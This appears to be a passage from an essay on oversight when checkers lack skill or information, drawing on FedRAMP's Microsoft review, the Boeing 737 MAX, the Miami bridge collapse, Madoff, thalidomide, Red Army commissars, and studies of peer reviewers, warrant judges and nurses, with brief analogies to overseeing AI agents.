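In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review after his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. The company would have to start again if it still wanted authorisation. One reviewer told the Justice Department that every time the team had managed to see inside a "black box", it had found a problem.

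Refusing was difficult by then, because the government already depended on the product. FedRAMP's public marketplace had listed GCC High as "in process" since the Justice Department's approval, and other agencies and defence contractors had adopted it. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor. Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department's chief information officer, sided with him. She had approved GCC High herself, and without FedRAMP's authorisation she would have been the official accountable for a serious breach. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions on GCC High.

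A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services. It found fundamental problems in how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It also noted that refusing authorisation would affect the agencies already using GCC High. FedRAMP authorised the product on 26 December 2024.

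In Aghion and Tirole's terms, FedRAMP had formal authority over GCC High but had lost most of its real authority. Its reviewers knew they had grounds to reject the product but felt unable to. They needed Microsoft's documents, and they needed to decide before other agencies came to rely on the product. Training would have helped the digital escorts, who could refuse a command but couldn't tell when they should.

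Their work still had some value. FedRAMP attached conditions to the authorisation, along with a cover report that listed the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. An agency that read the report would know more than one that saw only the marketplace listing. Microsoft says it has met the conditions. But the General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, now says the programme's job is only to make sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves whether a cloud service is secure enough. Many agencies lack the staff to do this thoroughly.

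The same office, FedRAMP, oversees the cloud technology behind the AI tools that agencies are now adopting. It says it works with "an absolute minimum of support staff", according to ProPublica, and former employees called it little more than a rubber stamp for the industry. A spokesperson for the General Services Administration replied that FedRAMP now has stronger oversight and accountability.

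The Justice Department also never learned from the long review of GCC High who was maintaining it. The department's rules allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver. In 2025 its officials discovered that Microsoft had been using engineers in China on GCC High too. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about its foreign engineers before 2020, though it acknowledges that the written security plan didn't mention them. A Justice Department employee told Dudley and Burke that officials there learned of the practice from ProPublica.

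## Inquiries and histories: aircraft, bridges, fraud, drugs and the Red Army

Journalists learned about Microsoft's escorts mainly from people who were willing to talk. Investigators in official disaster inquiries often learn more, because they can obtain internal emails, contracts and test results. Inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX, a bridge in Florida and Bernard Madoff's fraud recorded what each overseer saw and what each left unchecked. This section also covers thalidomide in the United States, where an overseer succeeded, and the Red Army's commissars, whose signatures never certified the quality of the work.

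| Case | What the overseer could see | What nobody independent checked | Who could refuse | Competence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Scattered documents, some out of date | The flight-control software as a whole | The regulator, which had delegated much of the work to Boeing staff | Probably large for this software |
| Florida bridge | The full design | The joints and the stages of construction | The reviewer, by not certifying the design | Moderate |
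| Madoff | All his books, and outside records on request | Whether his trades took place | The securities regulator | Large in trading, but irrelevant to the decisive check |
| Thalidomide | The maker's application and the medical journals | Effects on unborn children | The drug regulator | Small in pharmacology |
| Red Army | Every order and report | Military soundness, by design | The commissar, if he suspected treason | Large in military skill |

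### Software the regulator barely knew about

The 737 MAX is a version of a 1960s airliner with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down when a sensor shows the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

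The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved the design in March 2017. After the crashes, it asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review that approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so couldn't independently judge whether Boeing had proposed the right checks.

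Much of the trouble was a lack of information, and even an expert in flight controls would have struggled to judge MCAS from the documents Boeing gave the FAA. Many of these were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The FAA's engineers could not have learned from them which signals the software used or how far it could move the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but didn't update the certification plans to describe the extension. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

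The FAA was also short of skill and time. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. Some knew little about key parts of the MAX. Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people who approved work on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called delegation. The FAA at first let this unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. It initially kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated those too.

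Delegation can close the competence gap because the company's engineers know the aircraft, and most of the world's aviation authorities delegate. But delegation left Boeing's engineers overseeing their own employer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on them, and Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle problems inside the unit before going to the FAA's experts.

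Boeing also withheld information from the FAA. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained some 600,000 pages of records for their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA. In 2015 and 2016, Boeing engineers, including one authorised to act for the FAA, raised concerns about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and about whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. No rule specifically required them to pass these concerns on to the FAA, which didn't hear of them.

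Boeing had tried since 2013 to keep MCAS from being classed as a new function, which would have meant higher costs, more scrutiny and more pilot training. On 30 March 2016, hours after the MAX's senior managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, though it was poorly informed about the software. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS and had even less information to judge it by.

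Even Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing had designed the system, so he could have asked anyone there about it, but he apparently trusted his staff's proposal, like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

An overseer who knew nothing about the MCAS software could have asked Boeing for evidence that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, as the company assumed. MCAS moves the horizontal part of the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move only a little over one degree, which Boeing thought pilots could handle. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the four-second figure, and several in which pilots took much longer. But the figure came from the FAA's own guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming.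 Under that guidance, companies had to give a justification only if they assumed pilots would recognise a failure in less than one second.

The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer. That is plausible, but the team already knew which of the aircraft's many systems had contributed to the crashes. The FAA's engineers would have had to identify it in advance, from documents in which it didn't stand out.

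### What Boeing may approve now

The FAA took away some of Boeing's authority to approve its own aircraft after the crashes and has since returned it. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787. Each certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate when it leaves the factory. The FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft again from 29 September 2025, alternating weeks with the regulator. The FAA (2026) found that production quality over eight months was comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it let Boeing certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

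Having Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors alternate weeks comes close to an experiment in oversight. If the number of faults in the aircraft was about the same from week to week, and both groups found similar numbers, their catch rates were probably similar. Both rates could still have been low, because nobody planted faults to measure how many the inspectors missed. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing results, so they may have been more careful than they will be in future.

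This test also would not have caught the fault in MCAS. The software was part of the design, so an aircraft built exactly as designed would have passed either group's inspection.

The FAA now describes much closer involvement in approving new designs. When it approved the MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments, though it didn't say what share it had left to Boeing's unit. It approved the larger MAX 10 in October, according to Ryan's (2026) *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. In May 2025, the agency had renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf, for a term of three years.

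### A bridge reviewer who left out the joints

The engineer who reviewed a footbridge at Florida International University had the full design. On 15 March 2018, the unfinished bridge's 174-foot main span fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing six people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had badly underestimated the force on a joint where two of the bridge's supports met the deck, and had overestimated the joint's strength.

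Because the design was unusual, Florida's transport department required another firm to verify it with different software and methods. FIGG had planned to use one of its own offices and hadn't budgeted for an outside firm. When the department insisted, Louis Berger offered to do the review for $110,000, while two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then cut its fee to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven, but the written scope of work stayed the same.

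Louis Berger modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and didn't analyse the joints or the bridge's strength at each stage of construction. The reviewing engineer later said he had suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG and his firm hadn't agreed on the budget and time to do it. Louis Berger still certified that it had verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. The NTSB named the inadequate review as a contributing cause of the collapse.

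Louis Berger wasn't qualified to do the review. The state required at least three licensed engineers, each with five years' experience designing complex concrete bridges. In 2013 it had turned the firm down because its engineers' résumés didn't show that experience. But the department's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and Louis Berger told FIGG that it was. FIGG didn't ask for the official letter, and the department didn't check its own records.

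The lack of qualifications may have mattered less than the lack of time and money. The engineer knew that the joints deserved attention, and he didn't need to be a better designer than FIGG's staff to examine them. FIGG had disregarded reasonable estimates of the force from its own computer models, so comparing those estimates with the figures it used might have been enough to expose the problem. A fully qualified firm might have skipped the same work for $61,000, although a more experienced engineer might also have refused to certify the bridge without it. FIGG hired Louis Berger to check FIGG's own work, as Microsoft did with Kratos.

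The NTSB recommended that Florida explicitly require reviewers to check the forces at every joint and to submit their qualification letter before certifying a design. It thought the first requirement might have prevented the collapse. A specific list makes an incomplete review easier to spot, but whoever writes the list has to know in advance what reviewers should check.

The bridge also had warning signs that people without any training could notice. On 24 February workers heard a loud crack and found damage at the joint. After they moved the span onto its piers on 10 March, the cracks grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers often consider acceptable. FIGG decided to retighten the steel rods inside one of the supports. The span fell while a crew was doing this, with most of the road still open to traffic.

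According to the company that inspected the construction work, someone at a meeting that morning asked for an independent review of the plan. FIGG considered the retightening a return to an earlier condition, not a design change, so no review took place. The NTSB disagreed and said the retightening needed one. Boeing had similarly tried to present MCAS as part of an existing system. A worker who decides what counts as a change can keep work from reaching the overseer.

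### Madoff and the check that needed no financial skill

Bernard Madoff claimed to earn steady profits for his clients by trading shares and options. He made no such trades, and paid withdrawals with newer clients' money. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had the power to inspect all the books of Bernard Madoff's firm. After detailed complaints, it opened two investigations and three examinations. Yet it never checked his trades with an independent third party, according to the account of its inspector general's findings on Jim Hamilton Blog (2009).

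The SEC's staff lacked skill. *Inspector general concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Cooley, describes inexperienced teams that often consisted entirely of lawyers. One team looked for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its clients' orders, because its supervisor said that was the team's area of expertise. An overseer who chooses checks to match their expertise may be good at finding one kind of fault and still miss a much larger one.

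The SEC could have exposed Madoff without understanding his supposed strategy. A clearing house called the Depository Trust Company keeps a central record of the shares that brokers hold. If Madoff had bought the shares he claimed, his account there would have shown them, and an examiner with no financial training could have compared his claims with that record. Stabroek News' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009) reports that Madoff gave the SEC his account number during testimony and thought it was "game over". He was astonished when nobody followed it up.

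According to Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*, the inspector general concluded that a simple inquiry to any of several outside parties could have immediately revealed that Madoff wasn't trading on the scale he claimed. At least one senior SEC examiner understood that such an inquiry was essential because a man who steals his clients' money will also lie in his own records.

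Independent outside data can therefore replace a lot of skill. The colour-blind checker had to question the worker cleverly because she had no other source, but the SEC could have checked with others instead of relying on Madoff. Similarly, someone overseeing an AI agent can ask the bank whether the agent paid an invoice, even if she can't follow its reasoning about which invoices to pay.

An overseer who checks a claim against outside records has to get them directly from whoever keeps them. Madoff's staff forged clearing-house reports to show to people who asked for them. The check also works only if someone else has recorded what the claim is about. A clearing house can confirm that a broker holds certain shares, but not that they were a wise purchase, and the FAA could not have learned from any outside record how pilots would react to MCAS.

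Examinations that miss a fraud can also make it worse. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, found that when potential investors hesitated, Madoff reassured them by mentioning that the agency had already examined his business.

### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), blocked the sale of thalidomide in the United States before anyone had shown her what was wrong with it. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain, in September 1960. At the time, a company could legally start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

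Kelsey and her colleagues thought the evidence of safety was poor. Some of it was just doctors' favourable impressions, and the company had little data on how the body absorbed the drug or on the effects of long-term use. She told Merrell that its application was incomplete, and each resubmission restarted the 60-day review period. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage while taking thalidomide, and she asked Merrell about it. She then wondered what such a drug might do to an unborn child and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

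Merrell's staff contacted the FDA about 50 times to press for approval. They argued that nobody had proved thalidomide caused the nerve damage. Kelsey replied in May 1961 that the agency didn't have to prove harm, because the company had to prove the drug was safe.

In late 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed around 10,000 children worldwide.

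There was little competence gap between Kelsey and Merrell in the skill that mattered, though her success is sometimes told as a story of a lone official against the experts. She had a doctorate in pharmacology as well as a medical degree, and a chemist and another pharmacologist reviewed the application with her. Merrell knew more about this drug, but Kelsey knew enough about drugs in general to see which studies were missing. The permit engineer in New Orleans had no such knowledge.

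The burden of proof let her do more with what she knew. When the worker must supply evidence before approval, an overseer can stop work whose faults nobody has yet discovered. If she had to find a fault before refusing, every fault she couldn't find would get through. In 1962 Congress strengthened this principle by requiring the FDA to approve a new drug before it went on sale, so companies could no longer sell one just because the FDA hadn't objected. Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

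Demanding proof also holds back good drugs whose evidence is incomplete. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the tougher law had greatly reduced the flow of new drugs and left patients worse off overall. His estimate is open to dispute, but such losses do occur, and patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug rarely know it.

Kelsey's refusal also covered only sales. Merrell had already given more than two million tablets to over a thousand American doctors in what it called clinical trials, which did not then need FDA approval. The agency later counted 17 affected births in the United States.

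### What a commissar's signature certified

In 1918 Leon Trotsky was building the Red Army and needed thousands of the tsar's former officers, because the Bolsheviks had few trained commanders of their own. Many of those officers disliked the new government, so Trotsky paired them with commissars, trusted revolutionaries who often knew little about war.

Under his order of 6 April 1918, a military council's orders were valid only if at least one commissar had also signed them. By signing, the commissar vouched for an order's motives and signaled that he believed it served a military purpose, not a counter-revolutionary one. The officer alone was responsible for its military merits. A commissar who merely thought an order was foolish had to let it through and report his disapproval to the council above him. He could block it only if he had good grounds to suspect treason.

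This was a sensible way to divide the work, since commissars were better judges of loyalty than of tactics. But judging loyalty sometimes requires judging tactics. A commissar who couldn't tell whether a retreat made military sense would have had trouble telling whether it was treacherous. Microsoft's escorts had the same difficulty when a harmful command came with a plausible description.

Some officers did betray the Red Army. Mikhail Muravyov, who commanded its eastern front, rebelled in July 1918 and died when the Bolsheviks tried to arrest him. Nikolai Vsevolodov, who commanded the 9th Army, defected in June 1919. Requiring a commissar's signature could stop a treacherous order sent through the proper channels, but it could not stop officers like these, who could change sides without one.

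Most of the former tsarist officers stayed, and about 48,000 had served by the summer of 1920. Trotsky later recalled telling Lenin that there were a hundred reliable officers for every traitor, though he was defending his own policy. Even if he was right, the commissars may not have been what kept the officers loyal. Some officers were patriots, others needed the pay and rations, and in September 1918 Trotsky ordered the arrest of defectors' families. Nobody recorded how many treacherous orders the commissars blocked or how many sound ones they delayed.

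In the mid-1920s, as the army trained commanders whom the party trusted, it began to let them command alone. Stalin's government brought back the commissars in 1937, during its purge of the officer corps, and abolished them in 1940. It restored them in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion, and abolished them for good on 9 October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad.

According to the 1942 decree, commissars had originally been necessary because the army couldn't trust its military specialists. Commanders had since proved their loyalty in war, and many commissars had gained enough experience to take command themselves. Keeping two people in charge could now make it harder to lead the troops. Political officers stayed on as the commander's deputies but could no longer block his orders.

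So the countersignature ended when the government trusted the officers more and delay did more harm. Less checking would also be better under those conditions in Aghion and Tirole's model. But the government's trust was a poor measure of the officers' loyalty. It had restored the commissars in 1937 in response to conspiracies that its own police had largely invented.

### The cases that no inquiry examines

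Inquiries usually begin after an overseer has missed something. Suppose two regulators each review 100 dangerous designs, and one stops 95 while the other stops 5. If every missed design leads to an inquiry, the better regulator will be the subject of 5 inquiries and the worse one of 95, but all 100 will describe a failure. A reader who saw one report on each regulator couldn't tell which was better.

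The Joint Authorities Technical Review acknowledged that airliners worldwide had averaged about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that the FAA's certification process had played a major part in that record. But the record doesn't show how much of the safety came from the FAA's checks and how much from manufacturers who would have built good aircraft anyway.

Hindsight also makes ordinary shortcuts look more significant. Other Florida bridges may have had rushed reviews that left out the joints, and may still be standing because their designers made no mistake. Estimating how much a thorough review reduces the risk would require examining those bridges' files too. The NTSB could show that Louis Berger didn't check the joints that mattered, but not how often reviewers skip such checks.

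Successful refusals are even harder to study, because the harm never happens. Kelsey's refusal of thalidomide is an exception, since other countries had approved the drug and its effects there showed what it would have done in the United States. If every regulator had refused it in 1960, people might never have discovered the danger, and Merrell could have gone on complaining that an overcautious official had kept a useful sedative from American patients.

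## How many faults human checkers find: peer review, hospitals and courts

Journal editors can measure how often checkers miss faults, which accident inquiries can't show. Before a journal publishes a paper, it usually asks other researchers in the field to review it. An editor can add errors to the paper before sending it out, then count how many the reviewers report. Reviewers do the same kind of work as authors, so the competence gap is small.

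### Planted errors in scientific papers

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish and inserted eight errors. They sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers didn't help, and neither did making reviewers sign their reports. Reviewers who didn't know they were in an experiment didn't get significantly different results from those who did.

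In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues invented a whole paper for reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It described a fictitious trial of a migraine drug and contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who responded found about a third of the major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

In the largest experiment, Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published papers about randomised trials, inserted nine major errors into each and sent them to *BMJ* reviewers several months apart (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), by the same group, reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each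 paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

| Experiment | Errors counted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1998 | 8 | 25% |
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | 10 major | about 34% |
| *BMJ* training trial, first paper | 9 major | 29% |

These figures probably understate what reviewers could have found. One reviewer in the 1998 *BMJ* experiment, who hadn't known it was an experiment, later wrote to Times Higher Education about it. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted. Those three flaws were enough for an editor to decide whether to publish, without a list of the other five.

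A reviewer can reject a bad paper without finding most of its errors. In the training trial, untrained reviewers found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting it. If a reviewer has a 24% chance of spotting each error independently, she will find at least one of nine errors more than 90% of the time. But few real papers are that bad, and if a paper has only one serious error, she will miss it about three times out of four.

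Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection noticed a basic flaw, which was that the trial had assigned people to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it.

### Training and experience

Training helped a little. Before the second paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others received a package to study at home. The workshop group found an average of 2.96 of the nine major errors in that paper and the home-study group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. About four in five of the reviewers who gave an opinion had expected the training to improve their reviews.

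Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper (92% after home study and 84% after the workshop, compared with 76% without training). Every test paper deserved rejection, so the trial can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling bad papers from good ones or just made them stricter.

It isn't clear that long experience helps much more. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied editors' quality ratings of 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted higher ratings. But the ratings don't measure how many errors reviewers caught, because an editor who has overlooked an error won't mark down a reviewer for missing it. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers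 with extended training in epidemiology and statistics did produce better reviews.

### Judges of scientific evidence

American judges face a much larger competence gap when they decide which scientific experts a jury may hear. In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested whether judges could tell sound research from flawed. The judges read about a social psychologist who planned to testify in a workplace sexual harassment case. Her evidence was her own study of how sexually suggestive material affected men's behaviour towards women at work.

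Different judges read different versions of the study, as one of the researchers explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. One version was sound. Another had no control group, so there was nothing to compare the men's behaviour with. A third had a confound, meaning the groups differed in some other way that could explain the result. In a fourth, the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the participants.

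Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and the quality of the study made no difference. If the experiment had included only flawed versions, the judges would have seemed to catch 83% of the faults. But they rejected the evidence most of the time whether or not the study was flawed, which is the reverse of ritual approval.

The judges seem to have cared about quality, since their decisions correlated with how valid they thought the study was, but they had trouble recognising validity. Kovera and McAuliff found that judges with scientific training rated the sound study more highly than untrained judges did, while untrained judges gave higher ratings to the study with a confound. The training wasn't randomly assigned, so the trained judges may have differed in other ways. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal had no effect on the judges' decisions. Ignoring it was a smaller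 mistake than it might seem, because peer reviewers miss so many errors.

The experiment may make judges look worse than they are in court. Many may have objected to this type of testimony however good the study was, in which case its quality would have had little effect on their decisions. They also had no opposing expert to point out the missing control group, as a rival AI system would in debate. Judges' decisions were related to how well they thought cross-examination and opposing experts would expose flaws, so some who admitted weak evidence may have been relying on others to check it.

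### Search warrants in Utah

Judges also approve police searches. An officer applying for a warrant submits a sworn statement (an affidavit), and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. The judge usually knows more law than the officer but much less about the investigation.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 warrant applications that Utah police made electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's system recorded when a judge opened and decided each one. Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, and a tenth of the approvals took less than one minute. Judges approved over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew.

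Adults read non-fiction at an average of about 238 words a minute. Judges may read familiar legal documents much faster, but they gave many approvals too quickly to have finished the affidavit even at 650 words a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night. Reading the whole affidavit of nearly 2,700 words in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

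Judges can sensibly skim some of what they read. Affidavits for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers often differ in little more than names, places and dates, and many applications contain standard text that a judge has read hundreds of times. But the main results changed little when the researchers allowed for these reasons to skim.

The Utah judiciary disputes the findings. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) quotes the judiciary as saying it told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication. The judiciary's own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. This could be consistent with a median of three minutes, because a few very long reviews can raise an average a lot but barely change the median. In the researchers' data, the average was nearly 23 minutes,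 or nine after they removed 17 reviews that supposedly lasted more than 60 hours each.

### Why the warrant figures don't give an error rate

Neither the speed nor the approval rate shows how many approvals were wrong. Suppose judges refuse 70 applications out of 1,000, an approval rate of 93%. If exactly 70 were faulty, the judges may have caught every one. If 200 were faulty, they wrongly approved at least 130.

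To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed an independent judgement of which applications met the legal standard. They couldn't get one for the refused applications because they had no access to those affidavits. A high approval rate could also mean that the check works. Officers learn what judges expect, so a strict judge might approve nearly everything because the police have stopped sending her weak applications. The 98% figure also includes applications that officers improved after a refusal, including one that was submitted seventeen times.

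The differences between judges are more revealing. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application and others less than 80%. If two judges see the same mix of applications, only mistakes can make their refusal rates differ, so a gap of 20 percentage points means their error rates add up to at least 20 points. The gap doesn't show which judge is wrong, and the calculation assumes that each application has a right answer, which isn't always true of probable cause. The mix may also differ, because several officers told the researchers that they held applications back until a more favourable judge was on duty.

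About 7% of the judges had no law degree. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of approving an application were about 60% lower for judges with a law degree than for those without one. Judges with law degrees also took over five minutes longer on average, though the evidence for this is weak. More legal skill might therefore lead to more refusals, but so few judges lacked a law degree that something else about them could explain the gap. The figures also don't show that the extra refusals were correct.

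To look for faults, the researchers read 231 approved warrants chosen at random, and found several with very thin grounds. In one case, police who had found a stolen gun under a car's passenger seat got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show. The researchers also read 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One of them, approved in 39 seconds, let police seize a rose gold iPhone but didn't say whose. These examples show that judges approve some bad applications, but the researchers didn't count how many, and they knew that a judge had approved every warrant they read.

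Checkers who read more slowly would still miss some faults. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in a raid on her home. De Figueiredo and colleagues write that investigators later found officers had lied under oath to get the warrant. A judge can't discover such a lie by reading the affidavit carefully. But a careful reader could have noticed that the affidavit also gave little or no reason for entering without knocking. The judge reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes.

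### The second nurse

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how the doses had been checked then compared them with the patients' records to find errors. Unlike the warrant researchers, Westbrook and colleagues had a standard for deciding which doses were wrong.

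The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these, or 1%, got an independent check, in which the second nurse worked out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, as the assembler did when he told his inspector what figure to expect. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

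For these doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but this could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower odds to 21% higher. With only 36 independent checks, the study can't show whether independent checking works. It does suggest that the checks nurses actually made brought little benefit, though they took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

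The rules left double-checking optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked, a statistically significant difference. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd may get more attention from her colleague than one who only needs a signature. However, nurses who ask for optional checks may also be more careful in general, in which case the check itself might explain less of the difference.

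Observations in other children's units suggest why required checks become superficial. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* calls primed checking "performative at best" and a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. The units lacked people and time, and some staff thought a full check of a familiar medicine was pointless. One nurse, whose patient's dose hadn't changed for three shifts, said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably correct, but the same reasoning would let a wrong dose through every day until someone recalculated it.

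The barriers in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* are similar. They include interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available.

Hospital staff can find many errors when they look for them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with eight planted errors and hazards, the typical participant identified or avoided six. Yet only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and the typical participant did only one of the seven steps in the double check. The most common step was confirming the dose, which 48% did.

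*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review didn't define or examine the independence of the checks, so they may have been comparing one nurse's judgement with the same judgement plus a second signature.

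### When faults are rare

Most of what nurses and judges check is fine, and this in itself can make them miss more of the faults. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They varied how often a tool was present:

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

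In the low-prevalence effect, people looking for something that is rarely there stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they say they have found it.

Some of the misses come from pressing the wrong key. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Many volunteers had apparently seen the target but pressed the usual key out of habit. Wolfe and his colleagues later found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers. An "undo" button might therefore help someone who approves a bad item by reflex, but not someone who stopped looking too soon.

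Experts miss rare targets too. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They spread these over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

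In Aghion and Tirole's model, the overseer checks an excellent worker less because checking isn't worth her time. Even if she kept checking every item, the low-prevalence effect could lower her catch rate. She can still miss fewer faults in total when faults are rare. At the rates in Wolfe's experiment, volunteers looking at 1,000 images would miss 35 tools (7%) if 500 images contained one, and only 3 (30%) if 10 did. But the higher miss rate matters a great deal if any single miss could be a disaster.

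These experiments all involved searching images. Reviewing a contract or a computer program also takes reasoning, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

### Comparing planted faults with real work

Experiments with planted faults give a catch rate, but the artificial setting can raise or lower it. Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the papers were part of a study and didn't pay them, which may have made some less careful. Other reviewers realised that the faults were deliberate and looked harder. Faults were also far more common than in ordinary work. People tend to miss more faults when faults are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the reviewers' normal catch rate could be lower.

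Field data include the real workload, habits and pressure to approve, but they seldom show how many faults there were. Combining the two designs can help. Let *r* be the share of items that checkers refuse in real work. If an experiment with planted faults gives the catch rate *c* and the share of good items wrongly refused *f*, the share of items that are faulty is

$$p = \frac{r-f}{c-f}$$

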